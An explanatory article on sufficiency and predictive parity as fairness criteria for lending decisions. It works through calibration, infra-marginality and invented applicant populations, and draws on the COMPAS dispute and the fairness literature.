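# Equal repayment rates among accepted borrowers: sufficiency as a fairness criterion for lending decisions

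## Lending decisions, repayment and three ways to compare groups

Lenders decide on loan applications by predicting who will repay, and these predictions can affect men and women, or applicants of different races, unequally. Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical criteria for judging whether such decisions treat groups fairly, and sufficiency is one of the best known. Lending decisions satisfy sufficiency when people who receive the same decision have the same average outcome regardless of group. This means that accepted applicants repay at the same rate in every group, and rejected applicants would have repaid at the same rate in every group if they had received the loan.

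*Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes criteria closely related to sufficiency in research on educational and employment tests from the 1960s and 1970s. Interest became much wider in 2016 because of a dispute outside lending, which *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), by Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, recounts. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether the police will arrest a defendant again. It found that among defendants with no later arrest, black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that among defendants labelled high-risk, about the same share of each race was arrested again. Both findings were correct. ProPublica had sorted defendants by what later happened to them and Northpointe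 by what the tool had predicted, and one can sort loan applicants in the same two ways.

### Group, score, decision and outcome

The group, A, is the protected characteristic used to compare applicants, such as race or sex. This section uses two groups to keep the algebra short, but the definitions extend to more. The score, S, is the lender's estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. The decision, D, is 1 if the lender accepts the application and 0 if it rejects it. Real lenders also set the amount, interest rate and length of the loan, but Mitchell and colleagues note that research on fairness often reduces all of this to yes or no.

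The outcome, Y, equals 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if the applicant would default. In principle, every applicant has such an outcome, including those the lender refuses. But the lender sees it only after making the loan, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay, as Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues point out in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019).

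The outcome Y also depends on the terms of the loan and on decisions about other applicants. Someone who would repay at a low interest rate may default at a high one, and refusing a loan to one family member can change how much another is able to pay. The usual framework ignores these effects and treats Y as a fixed fact about the applicant.

A repayment rate means little unless one knows what counts as a default. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) used American credit scores from 2003 and counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account over the next 18 to 24 months. By that measure, people with a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, had a default rate of 18%. Their chance of defaulting on an individual new loan was only about 2%, so the same people look about nine times as risky under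 the first definition.

Many lenders turn scores into decisions mechanically, which makes the two easy to confuse, but *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues for keeping them separate. A lender can check a score's accuracy against repayments, but a decision has no true value to match and can be judged only by its purpose and consequences. The decision, rather than the score itself, also determines whether an applicant gets a loan.

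A cutoff links the two, and the cutoff comes from money. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender an amount g and a default costs it an amount c. Lending to an applicant with score s then brings in

s × g − (1 − s) × c

on average, which is positive when s is greater than c / (g + c). If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the cutoff is 0.80. Hardt and colleagues assumed a lender that breaks even at 82% repayment, which makes a default about 4.6 times as costly as a missed good loan. *Classification* uses a ratio of six to one, for a cutoff of about 0.86.

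If the score is close to the true probability of repayment, using a single cutoff for all applicants earns the lender the most, both overall and within each group. Mitchell and colleagues list this rule as a fairness criterion in its own right, because applicants with the same score get the same decision regardless of group. They add that any error in the score or in the lender's calculation of gains and losses also affects the rule.

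### The base rate and four conditional rates

The lending decision and the repayment outcome divide each group's applicants into four categories: accepted applicants who repay, accepted applicants who default, rejected applicants who would have repaid, and rejected applicants who would have defaulted. All the rates that matter here are ratios of the counts in these categories.

The base rate, P(Y=1 | A=a), is the share of all applicants in group a who would repay if they got a loan. It describes only the members of the group who applied. Lenders choose whom to approach with offers, and discrimination can happen before anyone applies, so comparing applicants can miss unfairness in how they came to apply.

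The other four rates each look at part of the group:

| Rate | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment rate among the accepted (positive predictive value, PPV) | P(Y=1 ∣ D=1, A=a) | Of the applicants who got a loan, what share repays? |
| Would-repay rate among the rejected (false omission rate, FOR) | P(Y=1 ∣ D=0, A=a) | Of the applicants the lender turned away, what share would have repaid? |
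| True positive rate (TPR) | P(D=1 ∣ Y=1, A=a) | Of the applicants who would repay, what share gets a loan? |
| False positive rate (FPR) | P(D=1 ∣ Y=0, A=a) | Of the applicants who would default, what share gets a loan? |

The two measures people most often confuse are the repayment rate among accepted borrowers and the true positive rate. Both start from the number of applicants who got a loan and repaid it. As Baumann, Hannák and Heitz explain in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022), the repayment rate divides that number by everyone who got a loan, while the true positive rate divides it by everyone who would have repaid one. A lender that makes a single loan, to an applicant who is certain to repay, has a repayment rate of 100% and a true positive rate close to zero. A lender that accepts everybody has a true positive rate of 100% and a repayment rate equal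 to the base rate.

When Y=1 stands for repayment, a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults. *Classification* warns that work on predicting default commonly calls default the positive class, so a false positive there is a good borrower whom the lender mistakes for a bad one.

Both kinds of mistake hurt applicants as well as lenders. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) describes the harm to applicants. A person wrongly refused a loan loses a chance to improve their social and economic position. A person who gets a loan and cannot repay it ends up in debt and will find it harder to borrow later. This is a reason not to treat acceptance purely as a benefit, the way one might treat college admission.

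A simple identity connects the base rate to the two rates that start from the decision. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, write it as

π = μp + (1 − μ)q

where π is the base rate, μ the share of applicants the lender accepts, p the repayment rate among the accepted and q the would-repay rate among the rejected. It holds within each group separately. The applicants who would repay are either among the accepted or among the rejected, so the base rate is an average of p and q, weighted by how many people are on each side of the decision.

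### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Most of the criteria in the literature are versions of three, and each of the three holds a different quantity equal across groups.

| Criterion | What it requires | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The lender accepts the same share of applicants in each group. | P(D=1 ∣ A=1) = P(D=1 ∣ A=2) |
| Separation | Among applicants with the same outcome, the lender accepts the same share in each group. | P(D=1 ∣ Y=y, A=1) = P(D=1 ∣ Y=y, A=2), for y = 0 and y = 1 |
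| Sufficiency | Applicants who receive the same decision repay, or would have repaid, at the same rate in each group. | P(Y=1 ∣ D=d, A=1) = P(Y=1 ∣ D=d, A=2), for d = 0 and d = 1 |

Independence is also called demographic parity or statistical parity, and separation is also called equalized odds. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) uses "predictive parity" as a collective label for statistical parity, equalized odds and equal repayment among accepted borrowers, while other authors reserve the term for some form of sufficiency. The formula in a lending paper is therefore a safer guide to the criterion than the name.

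Hardt and colleagues objected to independence partly because it ignores repayment. A lender could choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and still satisfy independence by accepting the same share of each. Hardt and colleagues proposed separation instead, along with a weaker version, equal opportunity, which compares only true positive rates. It requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in each group. Equal opportunity has become popular in lending research. *Accept or Deny?* (2025), which tested language models on loan approvals, measured fairness by equal opportunity and statistical parity, but not sufficiency.

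Mitchell and colleagues see separation as closer to the applicants' point of view and sufficiency as closer to the lender's, since separation requires similar treatment for people who are alike in whether they would repay. One argument for sufficiency is that nobody knows who will repay when the lender decides, so people should be grouped by something the lender knew at the time. Neither grouping is neutral. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that every such criterion depends on contestable judgements about what counts as a benefit and which people have an equal claim to it.

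A lender with perfect foresight, which accepted exactly the people who would repay, would satisfy separation and sufficiency together. It would fail independence whenever the base rates differed. Real lenders make mistakes, and for them the conflict is wider. Suppose independence and sufficiency both held. Then μ, p and q would each be the same in the two groups, so μp + (1 − μ)q would be the same, and that sum is the base rate. Different base rates therefore rule the combination out. For separation and sufficiency, *Classification* starts from another identity:

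PPV = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

If the two groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, both above zero, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher repayment rate among its accepted members. Independence and separation can both hold under different base rates only if the lender's decisions are unrelated to who repays. So when base rates differ, a lender that chooses better than at random but sometimes lends to a defaulter can exactly satisfy at most one of the three criteria.

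That result depends on the criteria holding exactly. Kozodoi and colleagues used seven real data sets to compare methods for making credit scores fairer, and found that several criteria can hold approximately at the same time.

As Baer, Gilbert and Wells stress in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019), the three criteria use only the group, the prediction or decision, and the outcome. With two groups, two possible decisions and two possible outcomes, that gives eight counts, four for each group. Two lenders with the same eight counts get the same result on all three criteria, even if one relied on income and the other on something much harder to defend.

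### An invented population of 2,000 applicants

A small, invented example illustrates these rates. Each of two groups has 1,000 applicants, and there are four levels of risk.

| Probability of repaying | Applicants in Group 1 | Applicants in Group 2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 300 | Accept |
| 0.85 | 200 | 300 | Accept |
| 0.60 | 150 | 200 | Reject |
| 0.40 | 50 | 200 | Reject |
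| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |

A probability of 0.60 means that 60 out of every 100 such applicants would repay, though nobody can tell beforehand which 60. In Group 1 the expected number who would repay is 570 + 170 + 90 + 20 = 850, a base rate of 85%. In Group 2 it is 285 + 255 + 120 + 80 = 740, a base rate of 74%. The groups contain the same four kinds of applicant in different proportions, and an applicant at 0.85 is as good a risk in one group as in the other.

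The lender knows these probabilities, so its score for each applicant is the true probability. No real lender knows them, but the assumption is useful because it rules out the most familiar explanations for a difference between the two groups' results, namely poor data and a score that underrates one group.

The lender accepts every applicant whose probability of repayment is at least 0.80, regardless of group. By the earlier formula, this is the right cutoff for a lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. No applicant's probability lies between 0.60 and 0.85, so the break-even point of 0.82 that Hardt and colleagues used would produce the same decisions. If the lender lost six times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, the cutoff would rise to just above 0.85, and the lender would reject everyone at 0.85.

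Under the current rule, the lender accepts 800 applicants from Group 1 and 600 from Group 2. The acceptance rates are 80% and 60%, so the decisions fail independence by 20 percentage points, even though applicants with the same chance of repaying receive the same answer.

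## What sufficiency requires of a score and of a decision

Sufficiency can apply to a lender's score as well as to its decision. For a score, the condition is that outcome and group are independent among applicants with the same score. With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, this means

P(Y=1 ∣ S=s, A=1) = P(Y=1 ∣ S=s, A=2)

for every score s that occurs in both groups. Statisticians write the condition as Y ⊥ A ∣ S. Once a lender knows an applicant's score, learning the applicant's group should not change its estimate of the chance of repayment.

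The lender's score in the invented population satisfies sufficiency because applicants with the same score are equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to. The groups have very different numbers of applicants at most scores, but sufficiency does not require these numbers to be similar.

*A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (Hertweck and Heitz, 2021) describes how a score could fail sufficiency. If bank clerks are more lenient about repayment deadlines with men than with women, men's recorded credit histories look better than they should, and women repay at a higher rate than men with similar histories. A score built on those histories would give a man and a woman with similar histories the same number even though she is more likely to repay.

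A score can also fail sufficiency because it omits relevant information. In a model by Baer and colleagues, race affects repayment only through the applicant's credit rating. The loan's interest rate also affects repayment but is unrelated to race. A score based on the credit rating alone satisfies sufficiency, but one based on the interest rate alone does not, because applicants with the same interest rate still have different credit ratings, and these vary by race. So a lender cannot achieve sufficiency just by removing race and everything correlated with it. The score has to capture whatever makes the groups' repayment differ, which is why Baer and colleagues see sufficiency mainly as a measure of how fully a prediction uses the relevant information.

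### Two equalities for a decision

For a decision, D replaces S. Since D has only two values, the condition requires the groups to have equal repayment rates among accepted applicants and equal would-repay rates among rejected applicants. Some authors state the second requirement using the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted. This is equivalent because the NPV is one minus the would-repay rate.

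Predictive parity, in the narrow sense, requires only the first equality, so a lender can satisfy it without satisfying sufficiency. The lender that loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan accepts only applicants with a score of 0.95, and its borrowers repay at 95% in both groups. Among the applicants it rejects, 70% in Group 1 (280 of 400) would have repaid, compared with 65% in Group 2 (455 of 700).

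Repayment rates can also be equal across groups among rejected applicants but not among accepted ones. If a default costs the lender as much as a repaid loan earns, the cutoff is 0.50 and the lender rejects only the applicants with a score of 0.40. The rejected applicants would have repaid at a rate of 40% in each group, but the accepted applicants repay at about 87% in Group 1 and 82.5% in Group 2.

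Both comparisons require people from each group. A lender that refused every applicant from Group 2 could not fail predictive parity, because it would have no Group 2 borrowers.

### One name for several conditions

Mitchell and colleagues complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" in research on fairness, and the term "predictive parity" is a good example. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used it for a single equality, that defendants who score above a high-risk cutoff on a criminal risk score like COMPAS reoffend at the same rate in each group. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, apply the same definition to loans. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) also uses this definition but allows the two rates to differ by a small tolerance ε, which is more practical for real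 data.

The two equalities together have other names. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) calls them "conditional use accuracy equality" and points out that Chouldechova's condition covers only one of the two predictions. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) calls them "conditional use accuracy" or "predictive value parity" and treats them as identical to sufficiency. Garg and colleagues also report the legal scholar Sandra Mayson's term, "overall predictive parity".

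Papers use the term "predictive parity" inconsistently. Benger and Ligett use it for both the sufficiency of a score and the sufficiency of a decision, as do Baer and colleagues, who credit Chouldechova with the term. *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (2023) uses it for the sufficiency of a score. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) gives it as another name for calibration and cites Chouldechova, although she defined the two separately and warned that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given cutoff.

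*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) describes tests that compare the "success rate of decisions" across groups. In studies of police searches, this is usually called the hit rate, the share of searches that find contraband. In lending, it is the repayment rate among accepted borrowers. Equal hit rates are therefore only the first equality, because the hit rate doesn't cover people who weren't searched.

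The meaning of predictive parity also depends on which outcome counts as positive in a study. If that outcome is default, the lender would reject applicants with a positive prediction, so equal positive predictive values mean that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have defaulted. This is the second equality, though researchers may call it predictive parity.

### Calibration by group

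Sufficiency compares the groups with each other, but it does not require the score itself to be accurate. Calibration by group adds this requirement:

P(Y=1 ∣ S=s, A=a) = s

for every group a and every score s that occurs in that group. Of the Group 2 applicants with a score of 0.85, for example, 85% must repay. *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* recommends this property for models that work alongside human decision-makers, because people can then interpret the outputs and compare them.

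Ordinary calibration, which does not take group into account, is much weaker. In the invented population, 1,590 of the 2,000 applicants would repay. If a lender gave every applicant a score of 0.795, the score would be calibrated, because 79.5% of them would repay. But it would be too low for Group 1, where 85% would repay, and too high for Group 2, where 74% would.

A score that is calibrated by group satisfies sufficiency, because applicants with score s repay at the same rate, s, in Group 1 and Group 2.

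The reverse is true after one relabelling. Suppose a score satisfies sufficiency, and let ℓ(s) be the share of applicants with score s who would repay. Because of sufficiency, this share is the same in every group where the score occurs, so a single conversion table works for everyone. Replace each score s with ℓ(s), and consider the members of group a whose new score is r. They may have had several different old scores, but each of those scores had ℓ(s) = r. At every one of them, a share r of the group's members would repay, so the same share would repay when they are combined. Hence

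P(Y=1 ∣ ℓ(S)=r, A=a) = r

which is calibration by group.

Garg and colleagues give an example with two groups of 100 loan applicants. In each group, 40 people have a score of 0.25, and 16 of them would repay. The repayment rate at that score is the same in both groups, but it is 40%, so the score is wrong. The other two scores, 0.50 and 0.75, are already accurate. Changing every 0.25 to 0.40 makes the whole score calibrated by group without changing the ranking of applicants.

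A credit score of 620 isn't a probability, so ordinary credit scores need a relabelling like this before they can be checked for calibration. Hardt and colleagues give a default rate of 18% at that score, so its new label would be the repayment rate, 0.82, provided the rate was the same in every group.

If the groups repay at different rates at the same score, no common table can fix this. In the example of the lenient clerks, the lender would need one table for men and another for women, which means using the applicant's sex to calculate the score. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, assume that a bank avoids this to comply with banking regulation.

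The small difference between sufficiency and calibration by group has also caused confusion over names. Chouldechova calls a score "well-calibrated" when it satisfies sufficiency, even if the score doesn't match the actual outcome rate. Garg and colleagues call such a score "calibrated" and reserve "well-calibrated" for scores that do match the rate. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) uses the word "sufficiency" to distinguish the first property from the second.

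### A decision as a score with two values

The relabelling also works on a decision, which can be treated as a score with two values. Each accepted applicant gets the label p, the repayment rate among all accepted applicants, and each rejected applicant gets the label q, the share of all rejected applicants who would have repaid. If the decision satisfies sufficiency, accepted members of each group repay at rate p, and rejected members of each group would have repaid at rate q. Both labels are then accurate in every group, so the score is calibrated by group, which is what "within-decision calibration" means. Conversely, if p and q differ and both labels are accurate in every group, the decision satisfies sufficiency.

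Garg and colleagues make the same connection using scores of 0 and 1, which works because their version of calibration only compares the groups. As probabilities, 0 and 1 would be accurate only if every accepted applicant repaid and every rejected applicant would have defaulted, which is almost never the case.

On this reading, the lender that accepts only applicants at 0.95 fails because of the label it gives rejected applicants. The label for accepted applicants is 0.95, which is accurate in both groups. The label for rejected applicants is about 0.67, because 735 of the 1,100 would have repaid. That is too low for Group 1, where 70% of rejected applicants would have repaid, and too high for Group 2, where 65% would have.

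The labels must be the same for all groups, or the test becomes meaningless. The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* gives an example with two groups of 50 people. In lending terms, the lender accepts 42 people from the first group, of whom 40 repay, and 18 from the second, of whom 10 repay. None of the rejected applicants would have repaid. Accepted borrowers repay at 95% in one group and 56% in the other, so the decisions fail sufficiency. But the post labels each group's accepted members with that group's own repayment rate, 40/42 or 10/18, and the resulting score is calibrated by group. It also satisfies sufficiency as a score, because the only value that occurs in both groups is zero.

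One could do this with any decision, however unequal the repayment rates. The labels would always be accurate because they would reveal the applicant's group along with the decision. A lender could even give everyone in Group 1 a score of 0.85 and everyone in Group 2 a score of 0.74. Those scores are also calibrated by group, although they ignore every difference between applicants in the same group. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* warns that a lender could manipulate calibration in ways that nobody could detect from scores and outcomes alone.

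### Risk classes

Many lenders work with something between a detailed score and a yes-or-no decision. They sort scores into a handful of risk classes and treat everyone in a class as equally risky. Hurlin and colleagues define sufficiency for this case too. If C is the class, the condition is

P(Y=1 ∣ C=k, A=1) = P(Y=1 ∣ C=k, A=2)

for every class k. (In their paper the letter D stands for the protected group, so their formulas look different from the ones here.)

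This definition applies to a score when each score is its own class, and to a decision when the two classes are accepted and rejected applicants. A lender can pass with one set of classes and fail with another. Merging two classes can create a difference in repayment rates between groups that neither class had on its own, or hide one that existed. If Group 1 repays more often at one score and Group 2 repays more often at another, the two gaps may cancel out when the lender puts both scores in the same class.

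Hurlin and colleagues also define sufficiency "at a threshold" for a score. This definition compares only the applicants above the cutoff, so it is equivalent to predictive parity.

To check the condition in data, a lender can count the people in each class who repaid and who defaulted, separately for each group, and then calculate the counts expected if repayment and group were unrelated within the class. The test squares each difference between the actual and expected counts, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. A large total is evidence against sufficiency, while a small one may be due to chance. The lender can run the test on all classes together, or on one class at a time to help locate a problem.

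They do not regard sufficiency as a strict condition. They argue that most machine-learning models are designed to achieve it and will do so if the other variables in the data predict the protected characteristic accurately. This argument applies only to the model's score, so a lender that groups scores into bands or applies a cutoff has to check again whether sufficiency holds.

### Outcomes other than repayment or default

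A borrower who stops paying after two months costs the lender far more than one who misses the last instalment, but both may count as defaults. A lender could let Y be the share of the principal that the borrower repays, from 0 to 1. The definition Y ⊥ A ∣ D still applies, and Baer and colleagues state sufficiency in this general form. The condition is then much stricter, because the whole distribution of repaid shares must be the same across groups among borrowers who receive the same decision.

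*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* defines the sufficiency of a score using averages, and the same definition works for a decision:

E[Y ∣ D=d, A=1] = E[Y ∣ D=d, A=2], for d = 0 and d = 1

When Y can only be 0 or 1, the average is the repayment rate and determines the whole distribution, so the two definitions agree. For other outcomes, they can disagree. Suppose each of two groups has 100 accepted borrowers with loans of the same size. In the first group, 90 people repay everything and 10 repay nothing. In the second, all 100 people repay 90% of what they borrowed. The average is 90% in both groups, and the lender recovers the same amount of principal from each, but the distributions of repayment differ.

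If the lender went back to a yes-or-no outcome, which group did better would depend on how repayment is defined. If repayment means paying back everything, the first group's repayment rate is 90% and the second's is zero. If it means paying back at least 80%, the first group's rate is still 90% but the second's is 100%. A lender could compare the variance of the repaid shares as well as their average, much as Baer and colleagues suggest for weaker forms of independence and separation.

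Loan size causes a separate problem. If one borrower repays none of a $1,000 loan and another repays all of a $9,000 loan, the average share repaid is 50%, but the lender has recovered 90% of its money. Two groups can match on one of these figures and differ on the other, because the average gives each borrower equal weight while the recovery rate gives each dollar equal weight. Neither figure includes interest or the timing of payments, which a lender would need to compare profit.

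## Why a calibrated score can still give unequal repayment rates

A lender can use a score that is calibrated by group, apply the same cutoff to everybody, and still find that accepted borrowers in one group repay more often than those in another. In the invented population, the score is the true probability of repayment and the cutoff is 0.80 for both groups, but accepted borrowers repay at 92.5% in Group 1 and 90% in Group 2.

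### The repayment rate is an average score

Suppose a lender accepts every applicant whose score is at least t. To find the repayment rate in group a, sort the group's accepted applicants by score. Because the score is calibrated by group, a share s of the people with score s will repay. The decision adds no further information, since everyone with the same score gets the same answer. The repayment rate for all accepted members of the group is therefore the average of their scores:

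P(Y=1 ∣ D=1, A=a) = E[S ∣ S ≥ t, A=a]

The same argument works for the rejected applicants:

P(Y=1 ∣ D=0, A=a) = E[S ∣ S < t, A=a]

*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general version for any rule that uses only the score and the group, including rules that make some decisions at random. The table applies the two equations to the invented population.

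| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted with score 0.95 | 600, of whom 570 repay | 300, of whom 285 repay |
| Accepted with score 0.85 | 200, of whom 170 repay | 300, of whom 255 repay |
| All accepted | 800, of whom 740 repay | 600, of whom 540 repay |
| **Repayment rate among the accepted** | **92.5%** | **90%** |
| Rejected with score 0.60 | 150, of whom 90 would repay | 200, of whom 120 would repay |
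| Rejected with score 0.40 | 50, of whom 20 would repay | 200, of whom 80 would repay |
| All rejected | 200, of whom 110 would repay | 400, of whom 200 would repay |
| **Would-repay rate among the rejected** | **55%** | **50%** |

The decision fails both of the equalities that sufficiency requires, even though the two groups repay at the same rate at every score. The gaps arise entirely because the groups have different mixes of scores. Among accepted borrowers, 75% of Group 1 have the higher score, compared with 50% of Group 2. The two scores are 10 percentage points apart, so the groups' repayment rates differ by 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points. The rejected applicants split in the same proportions, but their two scores are 20 points apart, so their repayment rates differ by 5 points.

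The equations also limit how far repayment rates can differ between groups. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) point out in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that the average of scores that are all at least t is at least t, and the average of scores below t is below t. With a calibrated score and a cutoff of 0.80, accepted borrowers in every group repay at a rate between 80% and 100%, so no two groups can be more than 20 points apart. A cutoff of 0.50 allows a gap of up to 50 points.

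### Infra-marginality

Economists call an applicant right at the cutoff marginal, because a slightly stricter lender would reject that person. The cutoff describes how the lender treats marginal applicants, while the repayment rate describes all accepted borrowers, including many whom the lender would have accepted under a much stricter rule. Groups can therefore face the same cutoff but have different average repayment rates. This mismatch is called infra-marginality.

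*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* credits Ayres (2002) with the first detailed discussion of the problem and illustrates it with police searches. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, while black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, regardless of race. Searches then find contraband 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% for black drivers. The gap is much larger than in the lending example because the drivers searched have chances far above the 10% cutoff.

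*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that the false positive rate, like the repayment rate, differs under a common cutoff when the groups' risks have different distributions, and it calls both rates "infra-marginal statistics". Infra-marginality is the main objection to treating a repayment gap as proof of discrimination. Group 1, for example, has both the higher repayment rate and the higher acceptance rate, and *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) treats that combination as insufficient evidence of a double standard.

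Different base rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap in repayment rates. A third group might have 400 applicants at 0.95, 400 at 0.85, 100 at 0.60 and 100 at 0.40, for a base rate of 82%, compared with 74% in Group 2. At a cutoff of 0.80, the lender accepts 800 of its members, of whom 720 repay, and rejects 200, of whom 100 would have repaid. The repayment rate is 90% among those accepted and would have been 50% among those rejected, the same as in Group 2. The decision satisfies sufficiency for these two groups because they have the same mix of scores above the cutoff and the same mix below it. They differ only in how many people are on each side.

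The gap also depends on how much the lender knows about each group. Suppose the lender can't distinguish Group 2's applicants at 0.85 from those at 0.60, perhaps because their credit histories are short. It gives all 500 of them a score of 0.75, and since 375 would repay, the score is still calibrated by group. But with the cutoff at 0.80, the lender now rejects all 500 and accepts only the 300 applicants at 0.95. Group 2 gets half as many loans as before, and its repayment rate rises from 90% to 95%. It now has the better repayment record among accepted borrowers, even though its base rate is lower and the lender knows less about its applicants.

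Poorer information can also lower the rate. If the cutoff were 0.70, the lender would accept the 500 applicants scored 0.75 and the 300 scored 0.95, and Group 2's repayment rate would fall to 82.5%. In all of these cases, Group 2 is the same 1,000 people with the same base rate.

### Why independence and separation survive a cutoff

Benger and Ligett point out that independence and separation, unlike sufficiency, carry over from a score to the decisions made by applying a cutoff to it. If a score satisfies independence, its distribution is the same in every group, so any cutoff accepts the same share of each group. If a score satisfies separation, people who would repay have the same distribution of scores in every group, so any cutoff accepts the same share of them and the true positive rates are equal. The false positive rates are also equal, because people who would default have the same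 distribution of scores in every group.

Independence (S ⊥ A) and separation (S ⊥ A ∣ Y) carry over from a score to any decision calculated from it. If the score is unrelated to the group, either overall or among people with the same outcome, so is the decision. Sufficiency (Y ⊥ A ∣ S) may not carry over, because it holds the score fixed. Replacing S with the decision D holds fixed only which side of the cutoff an applicant is on. Applicants on the same side can have different scores, and sufficiency of the score doesn't require the mix of scores there to be the same in each group.

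When base rates differ between groups, no calibrated score can also satisfy independence, so a lender can't avoid the problem by looking for one.

The gap can depend heavily on the cutoff, as it does for COMPAS, the criminal risk score at the centre of the ProPublica dispute. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that the score, which runs from 1 to 10, came close to sufficiency by race. At cutoffs of 4 or higher, rearrest rates among high-risk defendants, meaning those who scored above the cutoff, were also about the same for black and white defendants. But with a cutoff of zero, everyone is high-risk, and the two rates are just the base rates, 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. So a claim that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity has to specify the cutoff.

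### When one cutoff gives equal rates

The invented population has only four scores, so it is easy to try every cutoff that changes a decision.

| Lowest accepted score | Repayment rate among the accepted, Group 1 | Repayment rate among the accepted, Group 2 | Would-repay rate among the rejected, Group 1 | Would-repay rate among the rejected, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 95% | 70% | 65% |
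| 0.85 | 92.5% | 90% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 87.4% | 82.5% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.40 | 85% | 74% | nobody rejected | nobody rejected |

No cutoff gives the two groups equal repayment rates among both accepted and rejected applicants. The rates among accepted borrowers match only when those borrowers all have the same score, and the same is true for rejected applicants. As the lender accepts more applicants, the gap among accepted borrowers grows from zero to 11 percentage points, the difference between the groups' base rates.

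Canetti and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. They assume that scores are calibrated within each group and that the same scores occur in every group. If a lender accepts only people with the highest score, the repayment rate among accepted borrowers equals that score in every group. If it rejects only people with the lowest score, the share of rejected people who would have repaid is the same in every group. No other single cutoff guarantees either result.

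An example with two groups and ten possible scores proves that a calibrated score can still give unequal repayment rates among accepted borrowers. In one group, every score is equally common. In the other, the number of people at each score is proportional to the score, so high scores are more common. At every cutoff below the highest score, the second group has the higher repayment rate. Using a lottery for applicants exactly at the cutoff, with the same odds in both groups, doesn't remove the gap.

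The theorem shows that exact equality can't be guaranteed, but the gap can be very small. If the ten scores are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, a cutoff of 0.5 gives repayment rates of 75% in one group and about 79% in the other. A cutoff of 0.8 gives 90% and about 91%, a difference a lender would struggle to detect in a few thousand loans.

The exception for the highest score doesn't apply to scores that vary continuously from 0 to 1. Practically nobody has a score of exactly 1, so a lender that accepted only those people would accept almost no one.

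Canetti and colleagues also describe a case worse than any of these, where a calibrated score depends only on the applicant's group. If everyone in Group 1 scores 0.85 and everyone in Group 2 scores 0.74, as in the earlier example, accepted members of Group 1 will repay at 85% and those of Group 2 at 74%, however the lender picks them. Setting different cutoffs for each group can often equalise repayment when scores are more informative, but it doesn't help here. The lender can avoid the gap only by lending to no one in one of the groups.

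If two groups have the same distribution of calibrated scores, their accepted borrowers repay at the same rate at every cutoff, but the groups must then also have the same base rate, since a group's base rate is its average score. For equal repayment rates at one particular cutoff, it is enough that accepted borrowers' scores have the same distribution in both groups. A score with only two values, one on each side of the cutoff, also works, as Chouldechova notes, because all accepted applicants then have the same score, as do all rejected applicants. Otherwise, the repayment rates are equal only if the average scores of accepted borrowers happen to match. For example, if all accepted borrowers in one group have a score of 0.90, and those in the other are split evenly between 0.95 and 0.85, both groups repay at 90%.

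### Equal repayment from a miscalibrated score

Accepted borrowers in two groups can also repay at equal rates when the score is miscalibrated. Suppose a lender accepts 200 applicants from each of two new groups, X and Y. In each group, 100 borrowers have a score of 0.95 and 100 have a score of 0.85.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment at score 0.95 | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Repayment at score 0.85 | 85 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
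| Repayment among all accepted | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |

The repayment rate among accepted borrowers is 90% in both groups, so the decision satisfies predictive parity. If the rejected applicants in both groups would also have repaid at equal rates, the decision satisfies sufficiency too. But the score is calibrated only for Group X. In Group Y it is too high for half of the borrowers and too low for the other half, and the errors cancel out in the total. The score does not help predict which accepted members of Group Y will repay.

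These errors matter once the lender uses the score to make finer distinctions between borrowers than this decision requires. If it raises the cutoff to 0.90, Group X's borrowers will repay at 95% and Group Y's at 90%. If it charges higher interest at lower scores, half of Group Y's borrowers will pay more even though they are no riskier than the rest of their group.

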